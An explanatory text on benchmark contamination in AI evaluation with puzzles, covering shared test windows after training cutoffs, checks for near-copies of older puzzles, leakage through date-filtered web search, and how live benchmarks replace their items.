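The evaluator could compare A and B on 420 puzzles. Adding C cuts the shared window to three months and 180 puzzles, which makes every system's score less certain. If the source supplied only 15 puzzles a month, the three systems would share 45 puzzles and the margin of error would be almost 15 points. A ten-point difference between two systems could easily be due to chance.

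The monthly figure has to include only usable puzzles. *BioStudyBench* started with 404,019 records from three months and ended with 25 tasks. Most puzzle sources lose far less, but an evaluator who plans from the raw supply will usually end up with too few puzzles.

Published tests have shrunk in the same way. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, only the 29 problems from 2025, 20% of the set, came after the training cutoffs of all three models. The latest cutoff was Gemini 2.5 Pro's, on 1 January 2025. Lee and colleagues had ten protein targets that were new to GPT-4o (cutoff October 2023) but tested GPT-5.4 (cutoff August 2025) on only three.

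The evaluator can restore the puzzles by leaving out the newest system, but that is often the one people most want to know about. The evaluator can also wait for more puzzles to be published. In the invented example, two more months would add 120 puzzles and bring the shared window to 300. Sharma and colleagues compromised by opening their window on 1 May 2026, which was late enough for six of their nine models but too early for the other three.

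If one model's listed cutoff is too early, the first months of a shared window can also include puzzles that the model may have trained on. The latest cutoff on Chatterjee's list is 30 April 2026, for GPT-6 Astra, so all of the *Times* puzzles from 19 May onwards appear to be too recent for any listed model to have trained on. But OpenAI's summary for the EU, described in the previous section, dates the model's last data collection to 6 August. Someone who tested GPT-6 Astra on the whole collection today would have to discard the puzzles up to 6 August, which cover more than half of the period. Chatterjee's daily results don't depend on the listed cutoff. The program solved 126 of the 132 puzzles on the morning they appeared, when no model could have trained on the published versions.

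### One shared window or a separate one for each system

Instead of using a shared window, an evaluator can test each system on every puzzle published after its own cutoff. In the example, A would get 600 puzzles and C would get 180. This gives the most precise estimate for each system, but the scores are not comparable because the systems have answered different puzzles.

Scoring systems on different test windows can reverse their ranking. Suppose system A solves 60% of the 420 puzzles published from February to August and 50% of the 180 published from September to November, which happen to be harder. Its score over the whole window is 57%. System C can be tested only on the later puzzles and solves 52% of them. A leads by five points when each system is scored on its own window, but C leads by two points on the puzzles both systems answered.

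For this reason, tests that rank systems generally use the same window for every system. *ECP-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models promote entertainment content, uses only material released from 1 January 2026 because the latest cutoff among its models was December 2025. Several of the other models had cutoffs in January 2025, so the shared start date excludes eleven months of material that was not in their training data. In *BioStudyBench*, the cutoffs of the eight models run from September 2025 to June 2026. Its window of July to September 2026 excludes nine months of studies that could have been used to test the model with the earliest cutoff.

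A shared test window does not make the comparison completely fair. Puzzles from September are only a month or two newer than C's training data but more than eight months newer than A's. If the puzzles refer to recent events, as crossword clues often do, A is at a disadvantage unrelated to its solving skill. This problem affects contest mathematics much less.

The evaluator can use both designs in the same test by running each system on every puzzle it is eligible for and saving each result with the puzzle's date. The results for the shared window are then a subset of the saved results. The score on the shared window is the one to use for ranking, while the score on a system's own window better estimates how often that system solves puzzles from this source.

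### What to record for each puzzle

Either design requires a date for every puzzle. A label such as "clean" is not enough, because it applies only to the systems and cutoffs known when someone wrote it. If a developer later corrects a cutoff, an evaluator who kept the dates can recalculate the scores without running anything again. For each puzzle, the record should contain:

- the source and a permanent identifier, such as the crossword's number or the address of the post
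- the exact text given to the system, and the date the evaluator copied it
- the first public date, with the time and time zone if known
- the event behind that date, such as printing, the start of a contest or a post on a website, and a saved copy of the evidence
- the date the answer became public, if it differs
- the dates of any edits, and what they changed
- anyone known to have had the puzzle before publication, especially a developer
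- the reference answer, where it came from and who checked it

For a benchmark assembled from older material, such as IMO-Bench, the record should also include each problem's original contest and year. If the evaluator cannot find them, the problem has no usable first public date and should stay out of the test window.

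## Checking whether a new puzzle repeats an old one

The eligibility rule depends on the date a puzzle first appeared, but setters usually draw on older material. A crossword printed this morning may contain a clue from 1998, and a new contest problem may be an old exercise with different names. The system may have trained on the older version, so the evaluator has to check each puzzle in the test window for earlier versions.

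### Four kinds of overlap

A reprint is the same puzzle under a new date, like the 2004 *USA Today* crossword mentioned earlier.

A new puzzle can repeat an old one in different words. The first problem of the 2025 AIME asked for the sum of all bases *b* greater than 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base *b*, 17 means *b* + 7 and 97 means 9*b* + 7. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) matched the problem to a Quora question that asks in what bases *b* + 7 divides 9*b* + 7. Since 9*b* + 7 = 9(*b* + 7) − 56, *b* + 7 must divide 56. The only bases greater than 9 that satisfy this are 21 and 49, which add up to 70. Anyone who had read a solution to the Quora question would only have to discard the bases that aren't greater than 9 and add the rest.

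Setters also reuse parts of puzzles. The clue "Sandwich cookie" is an extreme case. More often, a setter writes a new clue for an old answer.

Finally, two puzzles can share a solution method. In one beginners' programming exercise, the solver must find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, this becomes the textbook task of finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found the textbook task, along with a program that solves it, in a language model's training data.

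### Earlier versions of 2025 contest problems

Balunovic and colleagues test language models on mathematics contests soon after they take place. They rely partly on the organisers, who check that their problems are original. They also used OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that runs many web searches and reports the results, to look for earlier versions of the problems from two 2025 contests. They found similar problems online for 8 of the 30 AIME problems and 1 of the 30 from the Harvard-MIT tournament. Six of the AIME matches are on Mathematics Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site.

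Some matches are looser than the Quora question. In one AIME problem, a circle of radius 3 inside a trapezoid of area 72 touches all four sides, and the contestant has to find the sum of the squares of the parallel sides. The problem on the matching page, from a tutoring site, uses a radius of 10 cm and an area of 510 square centimetres. A model could learn the method from that page but could not copy the answer.

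Balunovic and colleagues concluded that the matching problems were mostly easier ones and did not affect the overall results. The scores of strong models support the second claim. OpenAI's o3-mini, released a few days before the contest, scored 86.7% at its highest setting, equivalent to 26 of the 30 problems. Even if it recalled all eight matching problems, it solved 18 of the other 22, or 82%. The claim is less certain for weak models. GPT-4o scored 11.7%, equivalent to three and a half problems, which could all have been among the eight.

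### Repeated clues in new crosswords

Crosswords are easier to check because researchers have collected large archives of old clues. For *Language Models are Crossword Solvers*, researchers at the Indian Statistical Institute gathered 244 cryptic clues from the *Daily Mail* and the puzzle publisher Lovatts, and 200 from the *Guardian*, all published after 20 May 2024. They compared both sets with 665,497 older entries. They removed two duplicates from the first set, leaving 242 clues, and found none in the second.

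The main text describes comparing answers, but an appendix describes comparing clues. The appendix is almost certainly right, because crossword answers recur so often that comparing them alone would have flagged far more than two.

The check found only two duplicates among 444 clues, but it could have missed others. The older clues came from the *Times*, the *Telegraph* and the *Guardian*, so the check would have missed a clue that Lovatts had used before unless one of those papers had also run it. The *Guardian* clues in the archive stopped in October 2020, more than three years before the test clues began. A search for duplicates would also miss most reworded clues. The researchers acknowledged that the clues could have appeared before in some form, though they thought it unlikely.

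American crosswords probably repeat more, judging by the overlap between old clue databases and newer *New York Times* puzzles. Wallace and colleagues relied on repeated answers, since the first stage of their solver is limited to the 437,800 answers it trained on.

### Splits that keep answers apart

A date split leaves old clues in the training data, and a system may copy the answer to an old clue that resembles the new one. Researchers who train their own system can avoid this by splitting the clues by answer, as Efrat and colleagues did.

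In *Decrypting Cryptic Crosswords*, Rozner, Potts and Mahowald (2021) split 142,380 *Guardian* clues into training and test sets in three ways and trained T5, a fairly small language model, on each split. T5 solved 16.3% of the test clues when the split was random, and 3.2% when no answer appeared in both the training and test sets.

In the strictest split, all answers that began with the same two letters went on the same side, and the score fell to 1.1%. This rule keeps ABDICATE and ABDICATES together, because a model trained on clues for one can more easily solve clues for the other. A rule-based solver scored 7.3% on both the random split and the strictest one, so the drop again did not come from harder clues.

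Copying from similar clues probably does not explain the whole drop. A model trained on a fixed set of answers learns to favour them, and in the stricter splits none of them is correct. When Rozner and colleagues also trained T5 on American crossword clues and scrambled words, its score on the strictest split rose from 1.1% to 6.5%. They thought the extra training helped partly by leading the model to give answers from outside the cryptic training set.

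Sadallah, Kotova and Kochmar (2024), in *Are LLMs Good Cryptic Crossword Solvers?*, found a similar pattern in Mistral 7B, a larger model. It solved 13.0% of the clues on a random split, about 8% when each answer had only one clue, and 1.2% on the split by first letters. The set with one clue per answer was little more than half as large, which may account for some of the drop from 13.0% to about 8%.

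These splits don't help with a system that someone else has trained. Sadallah and colleagues also tested ChatGPT without training it on the clues, and saw no substantial difference between the random split and the split by first letters. OpenAI had already chosen its training data, so how the researchers divided their list made no difference. Someone testing a commercial system can only flag the new clues that resemble old ones.

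### Near-copies in an open training set

To find out how common near-copies are, researchers need access to a model's training data. Spiesberger and colleagues used Olmo 3, a language model whose developer, Ai2, publishes that data. They searched a random 1% of the pre-training text and all of the post-training data, about 260 gigabytes in total. They looked for copies of items from four tests:

- MBPP, a set of short Python exercises
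- a set of problems from the programming contest site Codeforces
- ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles
- the murder mysteries in MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories.

They used an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The closeness of two lists **a** and **b** is their cosine similarity,

(**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|),

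which is 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction. For each Codeforces and MBPP item, they took the most similar 0.1% of the texts in each of five training datasets. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then judged up to 100 of these per dataset, and a stronger Gemini model rechecked the pairs it flagged. A training text counted as a near-copy if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item.

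Every MBPP exercise had at least one near-copy, and so did 75.9% of the 468 Codeforces problems. Checking only the closest match lowered the Codeforces figure to 28.4%. Easier Codeforces problems were more likely to have a near-copy.

Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, because they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some near-copies. However, the judge also made errors that push the figures up. In a check against 190 pairs labelled by hand, it wrongly accepted as many as 5.5% of some kinds of non-matching pair. If a judge wrongly accepts a share *f* of such pairs and looks at *k* of them for each puzzle, the chance of at least one false match is

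1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*,

assuming that the errors are independent. With *f* at 5% and *k* at 100, the chance is over 99%. The recheck should have removed many false matches. The MBPP result is also fairly safe without it, because the closest match alone was a near-copy for about 90% of the exercises.

The filters that developers normally use removed few of the near-copies. The best one, OpenAI's method for GPT-4, looks for a shared run of 50 characters. It removed 6.5% of the near-copies for Codeforces and 0.3% for MBPP. All the filters together removed 10.9% and 0.6%, respectively.

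These filters mainly check for shared wording, which most near-copies lack. In 63% of the Codeforces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two problems had different statements but the same algorithm. Ordinary paraphrases made up 10% of the Codeforces pairs and 19% of the MBPP pairs.

The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data. Ai2 had reported the model's score on that test, and has since corrected the problem.

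The figures of 76% and 100% do not apply directly to puzzles published after a cutoff. Spiesberger and colleagues did not choose these tests for their dates, and MBPP had been public since 2021, years before Olmo 3. Some of the near-copies may come from the test items themselves, and a date split would remove all of those. The rate for new puzzles is therefore probably lower, but it is unlikely to be zero, because two people can write problems that use the same algorithm years apart, and a date split leaves the older one in the training data.

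### What training on near-copies does to scores

Spiesberger and colleagues then measured how much training on near-copies raises test scores. They split each of three tests in half and trained Olmo 3 on copies of one half, with worked solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. Some runs used exact copies and others used near-copies made for the experiment. They tested each model on the original items from both halves and on a related control test that they had not copied. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with ranges where they tried several kinds of near-copy.

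| Test | Before training | After exact copies: copied half / other half | After near-copies: copied half / other half | Control test: before / after near-copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 85.7–87.5 / 86.0–87.9 | 28.3 / 28.3–29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 28.0–39.2 / 28.4–36.8 | 50.1 / 49.3–50.7 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 | 55.3 / 67.0 |

Training on near-copies raised the MuSR score by about 20 points, as much as training on exact copies did. The score rose equally on the half of the puzzles that had no copies, so the model had learned something about how mysteries of this type work rather than only memorising particular ones. Training on the most similar texts that were not near-copies hardly changed the score, so a shared topic was not enough to raise it.

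The ZebraLogic results are harder to interpret. Near-copies gave almost no benefit, and one heavily altered kind lowered the score by more than 8 points. Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of these puzzles.

Spiesberger and colleagues call the pattern "shallow generalization", meaning that the gains extend to the rest of the same test but not to related tests. The controls make this hard to establish. MuSR's control was another set of mysteries, on which Olmo 3 scored 28% when guessing would give about 24%, so it may have been too hard to show an improvement. ZebraLogic's control was a set of science questions rather than related puzzles. On MBPP, near-copies raised the control score by almost 12 points, which looks more like a general gain in programming skill.

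A further experiment tested a more realistic amount of near-copies. The researchers trained three models on 10,000 ordinary examples each, then repeated the training with 500 of the examples replaced by near-copies of MuSR puzzles. There were four near-copies for each of 125 puzzles and none for the other 125. After ten passes through the data, the models trained with near-copies scored 13 to 17 points higher than those trained without them on the copied puzzles, and 10 to 11 points higher on the rest. For Olmo 3, some of the gap on the uncopied puzzles arose because the model trained without near-copies got worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

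The dose of near-copies was realistic for MBPP, where about 4 in every 10,000 training examples were near-copies of any given exercise. The search found no near-copies of MuSR. A newly written puzzle is probably more like MuSR in this respect, so the 10-point gain is a poor estimate of how much near-copies inflate scores on new puzzles.

### Where contamination ends and learning begins

People also improve by practising on similar puzzles, and few people would call that cheating. Contestants work through old papers to pick up methods, and crossword solvers get better by learning the stock clues. On this view, reusing an algorithm from an earlier puzzle is ordinary learning, and most of the Codeforces near-copies are not contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues consider a broader version of this objection, that developers may want to include every common task in the training data, and that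 a system that can do them all is useful even if it generalises poorly.

They reply that evaluators should then say openly that their tests do not use unfamiliar problems. They add that even very thorough coverage of known tasks may not prepare a system for new ones. A language model may also have trained on most of the problems ever posted online, while a contestant may practise on a few thousand, so the model may only need to recognise a problem that a person would need real insight to solve.

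Which view is right depends on what the score is for. An evaluator who wants to predict how a system will do on next month's crosswords from the same newspaper should keep the stock clues, because those puzzles will contain them too. An evaluator who wants to show that the system can work out unfamiliar clues should remove them.

One workable test is whether the older item supplies the answer or only a way to find it. Reprints, repeated clues and the Quora question supply the answer, so they count as contamination. The trapezoid page supplies a method that the system still has to apply to new numbers. The distinction is less clear in programming, where the answer is itself a method. A stored program for the largest-sum task needs only one extra step to solve the exercise with 0s and 1s. Evaluators should therefore flag programming problems that share an algorithm with an older one, even if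 they keep those problems in the main score.

### A checking procedure

The evaluator first needs older material to compare the puzzles with. If the system's training data is public, they should search that. Otherwise they need a large archive of older puzzles of the same kind, including back issues from the same publisher. The checks below are ordered from least to most effort.

1. Look for exact matches, ignoring capitals, spacing and punctuation. For crosswords, compare each clue together with its answer, and compare whole grids to catch reprints with a few altered clues.
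2. Look for overlapping phrases. A shared run of 13 words or 50 characters is a reasonable test for contest problems. Most crossword clues are too short for that, so compare the share of words they have in common.
3. Run a similarity search and keep a fixed number of the closest matches for each puzzle, perhaps 100. A similarity threshold does not separate near-copies cleanly. In Olmo 3's data, they made up 60% to 85% of the sampled pairs with a similarity above 0.8, and many others scored lower.
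4. Have a person or a language model judge the matches and record the kind of overlap. Test a model judge on pairs that people have labelled, and have a person confirm every puzzle it flags.
5. Search the web for earlier versions of the remaining puzzles, looking only at pages older than the puzzle. Try the original wording, then a plain restatement. A search for "17" and "97" would probably have missed the Quora question, which uses neither number.

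Search engines can get dates wrong, so the evaluator should confirm the date of each match on the page itself or in a web archive. The evaluator should also avoid pasting unpublished or very recent puzzles into an AI search tool whose developer may train on users' queries.

When a puzzle has an earlier version, the evaluator applies the eligibility rule to that version's date instead of the puzzle's own. The puzzle can stay if the earlier version also appeared after the training cutoff and the safety margin. Otherwise, the evaluator should flag the puzzle and keep a link to the match.

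If an evaluator finds no match, an earlier version of the puzzle may still exist somewhere they didn't search. They should list the places they searched with the results, because a search of one newspaper's archive is much weaker evidence than a search of the full training data.

### Reporting scores with and without flagged puzzles

The evaluator should decide which kinds of overlap to exclude before seeing any scores, to avoid the temptation to choose the rule that gives the more interesting result. The main score should exclude reprints, reworded versions and repeated clues. It can include puzzles that share only a method with an older puzzle, with a second score that excludes those too. The report should also give the score on all the puzzles and the number flagged for each kind of overlap.

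Suppose a test has 200 puzzles and the evaluator flags 20 of them. A system solves 18 of the flagged puzzles and 99 of the other 180. Its score is 58.5% on the full set and 55% without the flagged puzzles.

This system solved 90% of the flagged puzzles and 55% of the rest, but contamination may not explain that gap. The AIME problems with earlier versions online and the Codeforces problems with near-copies were mostly easier than the others. A system that had trained on none of the earlier versions would probably also do better on the flagged puzzles. If the source publishes how many people solved each puzzle, the evaluator can compare flagged and unflagged puzzles of similar difficulty.

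An earlier version of a puzzle may predate one system's training cutoff but not another's, so the puzzle can be flagged for only some of the systems tested. To rank the systems fairly, the evaluator should remove a puzzle for all of them if it is flagged for any.

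## Running the test and replacing puzzles as they age

A puzzle that passes the checks on its date and its earlier versions is new to the system on the day it appears. After that, copies of the puzzle and its answer spread online. How much this matters depends on how soon the evaluator runs the test and whether the system can search the web.

### Testing soon after publication

Waiting doesn't change what a fixed set of weights has trained on, so delay matters mainly for models on a developer's servers, where the developer might replace the weights. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models forecast events, using results from 45 separate batches of runs. Its records could not show whether a developer had updated a model between batches. An update is less likely during a test that takes a few hours or days.

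Evaluators often run each puzzle several times because a model's answers may vary. Every run through a developer's service sends the developer the puzzle and its model's answer. If the account's terms allow training on this material, both may end up in the next model's training data. That matters little for a newspaper crossword, which will reach the web anyway, but it could spoil a private puzzle for later tests. A search tool spreads the text further, since a model looking up a clue will usually include the clue's words in its query. Ma and colleagues logged 73,605 search requests to an outside provider.

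The evaluator should check the terms first and do the repeat runs close together. They should also use older puzzles to settle the instructions to the system, because repeatedly adjusting the instructions and rerunning the test puzzles will produce instructions that suit those puzzles in particular.

### Why web search defeats a date split

A date split doesn't stop a system from looking up answers during the test. A system stuck on a crossword clue could search for its wording and find the answer on a solver's blog. Its score would then partly measure how well it looks up answers.

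The simplest remedy is to turn search off. An evaluator running the system on their own computer can disconnect it from the network. With a commercial model, the evaluator can leave the search tool out of the request, but Ma and colleagues point out that this cannot rule out hidden searches or stored pages on the provider's side. Testing at the moment a puzzle is published gives better protection, because there is no published solution to find.

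Some evaluators allow search, for instance because people will use the system that way or because the clues refer to recent news. They need to block pages published after the puzzle.

### How well date filters work

Search engines let users ask for pages from before a given date, but the results often contain later information. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for pages relevant to 393 forecasting questions with known outcomes, limiting each search to pages from before the day the question opened. They collected about 100 pages per question, and a third of the pages contained information from after that day. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained strong evidence of the outcome, and for 41% at least one page contained the outcome itself. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

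A language model graded the pages and agreed with human graders on 76% of a sample, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But grading errors are unlikely to explain leaks on this scale.

Many of the leaks came from pages that had changed since their listed date. A missile database first published in 2017 included launches up to 2023. A 2016 article listed a related story with a headline from December 2023. Other pages displayed the wrong date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) adds that later events can affect the ranking of old pages. A search for "October 7", limited to pages from before 2022, ranked articles about conflict in the Middle East highly, although the Hamas attack that made the date famous happened in 2023.

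El Lahib and colleagues also measured the effect on forecasts using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Perfect forecasts score 0, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.242 with pages free of later information, about the same as with no pages. It scored 0.108 when given the pages that stated the outcome or gave strong evidence of it. All 93 questions in this comparison had at least one page that stated the outcome, so the effect on an ordinary set of questions would be smaller.

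Pages are updated more as time passes. Later information appeared in 46% of the Google pages for questions from 2021, compared with 27% of those for questions from 2025. Testing early therefore also makes a date filter more reliable.

### Stricter limits on what a system can read

Ma and colleagues added a second check. Their software set the date limit, so the model under test could choose only its search terms. Another language model then read each result and removed any that mentioned something from after that date.

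They compared these conditions on 300 forecasting questions. The model GLM-5 scored 45.5 out of 100 without search, 72.5 with the date filter alone, and 56.1 when the second check also removed results. Across four models, the second check lowered scores by 12.7 to 16.4 points. Scores for all 27 model configurations in their main test spanned only 11 points, so a difference in filtering could outweigh a difference between models.

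Removing leaks explains only part of that drop. The check kept only 40% to 43% of the results, and those it discarded included schedules and speculation about later dates, which a forecaster could fairly have used.

In an audit of 10,000 results that passed both filters, 137 (1.37%) still reported later facts. If a model reads about seven such results per question, as these models did, the chance of at least one leak is

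1 − (1 − 0.0137)⁷ ≈ 9%,

assuming that leaks are independent. The leaked fact may have nothing to do with the question, so the share of answers affected is probably lower.

The date limit was one day before the recorded date of each outcome. This failed for a question about the top three drivers in the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix. The recorded date was 8 June, so the filter allowed pages dated 7 June, including a report of the race. One configuration of GPT-5.3 Codex found the report and answered correctly in all three attempts. Another configuration answered without searching and was wrong every time. Ma and colleagues kept the question in their results and reported the problem, because removing questions after seeing the answers would have changed the test.

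Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Investor's Last Exam*, replaced the live web with a stored collection of financial documents. They keep every version of a document, including revisions, and record when each one became available. The system can use a version only if it became available before the task's cutoff. A record with a date but no time of day becomes usable only after that day has ended. The same rules cover searches, downloads and saved results, and the system's workspace has no network connection.

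A task about Tesla shows why a stored collection is useful. GPT-6 Astra searched the public web for pages from before 24 March 2026 and got one from 2 July that reported the company's actual second-quarter deliveries. The stored collection avoids this problem, but it contains 3.43 million document versions and takes up 1.52 terabytes, far more than most puzzle tests could justify.

### Which of these rules suit puzzles

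The information limit for a puzzle has to come before the puzzle's first public date, even if the official solution comes out a week later, because the puzzle already has an answer when it appears. A forecasting question has no answer when it opens, so its limit only has to come before the outcome.

The one-day offset is a sensible minimum. For a puzzle published on 10 June, the system could use material available by the end of 9 June, or 8 June if the time zone is unclear. The rules for records without a time of day and for document versions also apply unchanged. The version rule matters because a web page of crossword answers can be updated with today's answer and still show a date from years ago. The Monaco error is a reason to base the limit on the puzzle's first public date, which may be earlier than the date in an archive's records.

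The content check used by Ma and colleagues would need changing for puzzles. It looks for events after the date limit and is not given the question, so it would pass a forum post that solves a riddle without mentioning any such event. The check should instead compare each page with the puzzle's text and remove pages that quote or closely paraphrase it. It should not be given the answer, since it might then remove dictionary entries that a solver could fairly use.

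Few puzzles require searching the whole web. For most crosswords, a dictionary and an encyclopedia saved before the puzzle was published would be enough, and contest mathematics requires no search.

### How LiveBench replaces its questions

Turning off search protects the current test, but the puzzles may still end up in later systems' training data, because developers collect new data for each model. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software-repair tasks, in February 2026 because the set was "increasingly contaminated". Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the reference solution or exact details of the problem for some tasks.

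*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2025) deals with ageing by replacing questions. Its puzzles include logic-grid puzzles, contest mathematics and Connections, a *New York Times* game in which players sort words into related groups. White, Dooley and colleagues planned to replace about a sixth of the questions each month, so that the whole set turns over in roughly six months. They mainly replace the oldest tasks and those that are easiest for current models. They also keep the newest questions private for a month.

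The first update added 90 questions and brought the total to 1,000. The second replaced 132, a little less than a sixth.

Even on schedule, much of such a test is older than the newest systems. If the oldest questions always go first, the share of questions that are newer than a cutoff *m* months ago is

*m*/6, up to a maximum of 1.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about a month after its last data collection. Only about a sixth of a set renewed this way would have been written since then. If the questions to replace were chosen at random, the share written after the cutoff would be 1 − (5/6)^*m* after *m* months, and a third of the questions would still be older than the cutoff after six months. LiveBench's rule probably gives a share between those of the two methods.

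A question's date can also make it look newer than it is. White and colleagues based some of their mathematics questions on contests from the previous 11 months, changing the wording and the order of the answers. The eligibility rule uses the date of the original contest problem.

*Position* (2026), from May, uses results from 21 sets of LiveBench tasks, up from 18 in the 2025 paper. It describes monthly updates but doesn't establish that every update appeared, so anyone using LiveBench in late 2026 should check the date of the current questions.

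### How LiveCodeBench grew and stopped

LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests, adding new ones while keeping the old. Each problem has a contest date, so an evaluator can select those published after a system's cutoff. The *LiveCodeBench* page on systems-analysis.ru lists six releases, which grew from 400 to 1,055 problems. The sixth covers contests up to April 2025, and no newer release had appeared by July 2026. In October, *Beyond Passing Tests* still described the sixth release as the latest.

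A large collection can contain no problems that are new to a recent system. For GPT-OSS-120B, at least 443 of the problems came out after its stated cutoff in mid-2024. None came out after its release in August 2025, so an evaluator who uses the stricter release-date rule has no problems left for it or for any model released since.

LiveCodeBench Pro, a harder test, added problems every quarter, but its last public set covers July to September 2025, so an evaluator testing a 2026 model has to collect problems from newer contests. *Beyond Passing Tests* names two tests that were still adding tasks, SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live, but their tasks are software repairs, which are less like puzzles.

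Replacing every item each time the test is run avoids the problem of old items. *Uncheatable Eval* does this with ordinary text, and collected 7,000 new samples in July 2026. It measures how well models predict the text, so nobody has to write or check answers. Puzzles need checked answers, so replacing them all takes much more work.

### Choosing between a short window and a long one

A short test window keeps the puzzles fresh but makes the score less certain. With 60 usable puzzles a month and a true score near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about ±12.7 points for one month, ±5.2 for six months and ±3.7 for a year.

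Suppose that the latest six months are safe but the six before them may contain leaked puzzles, which the system always answers correctly. If a share *c* of those older puzzles leaked, the score on the full year rises by

½ × *c* × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25*c*.

A 4% leak raises the score by one point, and a 20% leak raises it by five. Adding more puzzles reduces random error but not the upward bias from contamination.

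We can estimate when the longer window stops being worthwhile by comparing each window's total error, which is the squared bias plus the squared standard error. The standard error is 2.64 points for six months and 1.86 points for a year. The total errors are equal when the longer window's bias is about 1.86 points, which happens if roughly 7% of the older puzzles have leaked. An evaluator who suspects a higher leak rate should use the shorter window. One who doesn't know the leak rate should report the six-month result as the main one, because it is safer, and the full-year result beside it.

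An evaluator can get a long window of fresh puzzles by testing systems on each puzzle the day it appears and adding up the results over several months, as Chatterjee did with the *Times* crosswords. This only works for systems that are available throughout, and the evaluator has to make sure they don't change.

### Comparing scores from different windows

Puzzles from different months may differ in difficulty. This is likely with LiveBench because it replaces its easiest tasks, so the same system could score lower on a later version. According to Epoch AI's *LiveBench* page, each release has a fixed set of tasks, which allows fair comparisons within that release.

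The evaluator can compare scores across releases by running an older system on both sets. If it scores 50% on the spring puzzles and 44% on the autumn ones, the evaluator might expect a new system that scores 60% on the autumn puzzles to score about 66% on the spring ones. This assumes that the change in difficulty affects both systems equally. The older system's training cutoff must also precede both sets, or leaked puzzles may have raised its spring score.

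The adjustment is also imprecise. With 200 puzzles in each set, the margin of error on the six-point difference is almost ten points. Rerunning several older systems helps somewhat, but they are all tested on the same sample of puzzles. White and colleagues planned to limit their leaderboard to 50 models and test them on about 200 questions a month, partly to keep the testing affordable.

Every score should come with the release name and exact test window. In LiveCodeBench's software, the setting for the latest release can select a different set of problems after an update, so two people who used the same setting may have run their tests on different problems.

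### Private puzzles and generated puzzles

Evaluators can also keep the test puzzles secret. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation in several languages, publishes its rankings and a few sample questions but keeps the actual test questions private. A private set can stay useful for years, but outsiders cannot check its answers or repeat the test, and its owners still have to send the questions to the developer of any model they test through a commercial service.

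Generated puzzles don't need to stay secret for long, because software can produce a new set for each test. In *CrossWordBench*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) built crossword grids automatically and filled them with existing words and clues. Their main English set has 100 small grids and 100 larger ones, with cryptic clues from a public collection. Other sets use dictionary definitions or questions from an existing test.

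The new grids reuse many old clues. Leng and colleagues accept that a model may have trained on these clues and argue that a new grid still makes a different puzzle. The words do cross differently, but a model that remembers the answers to the clues still has a large advantage. The evaluator would have to date each clue separately to remove that advantage.

Their crosswords also look rather different from those in newspapers. Answers in the small English grids average 3.6 letters, some have only two, and black squares fill almost 40% of the space. DeepSeek-R1 solved 65% of the words in these grids, but that score is weak evidence of how it would do on a newspaper crossword.

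| | Newly published puzzles | Private puzzles | Generated puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | none needed after the test | needed for as long as the set is in use | needed only until the test |
| Main cost | collecting, dating and replacing puzzles | writing puzzles and protecting them | building the generator and checking its output |
| Outside checking | anyone can check the puzzles and answers | only people the owners trust | anyone can, if the generator and puzzles are published |
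| Resemblance to human-made puzzles | exact | close, if people write them | varies, often limited |

Newly published puzzles are the best choice for most tests of crosswords or contest problems because others can check the result. Private puzzles make more sense when few new ones are published. LiveBench offers a useful compromise by keeping its newest questions secret for a month, after which outsiders can examine them.

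### What each safeguard leaves open

Angulo and colleagues divide contamination into five types according to what reaches the system and when. Direct contamination is the test item itself, including translations and paraphrases. Derivative contamination is the material used to write the item. They count exposure as direct rather than derivative if keeping the test secret would have prevented it. By this rule, the old clues in CrossWordBench are derivative, because they were public before anyone built the test.

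"Temporal" contamination occurs when a system has trained on the outcome it is supposed to forecast. It rarely affects puzzles, because their answers exist from the start. "Distributional" contamination occurs when a system has trained on so many similar items that it can follow a familiar pattern without the intended reasoning. "Acquired" contamination occurs when a system gets the answer during the test.

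| Type | Newly published puzzles | Private puzzles | Generated puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | prevented if the dates are right | prevented while the set stays secret | prevented for new puzzles |
| Derivative | possible | possible | likely if the generator reuses clues |
| Temporal | prevented | possible, but rare for puzzles | possible, but rare for puzzles |
| Distributional | possible | possible | possible |
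| Acquired | likely if the system can search | possible through files on the test computer | possible through files on the test computer |

A private set prevents direct contamination, and it also keeps a system from finding the answers online as long as nobody has posted them. Angulo and colleagues say that it prevents only direct contamination, which is slightly too strict. But a private set does nothing about old source material or familiar patterns.

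A recommended check for distributional contamination is to decide on harmless changes before the test, such as new names, different numbers or an irrelevant extra sentence, and then compare scores on the original and changed items. This suits contest mathematics but is hard to do with a cryptic clue, where changing one word usually destroys the wordplay. Generated puzzles are easier to vary, but if a developer has trained a system on thousands of puzzles from a public generator, the system might do well on every version.

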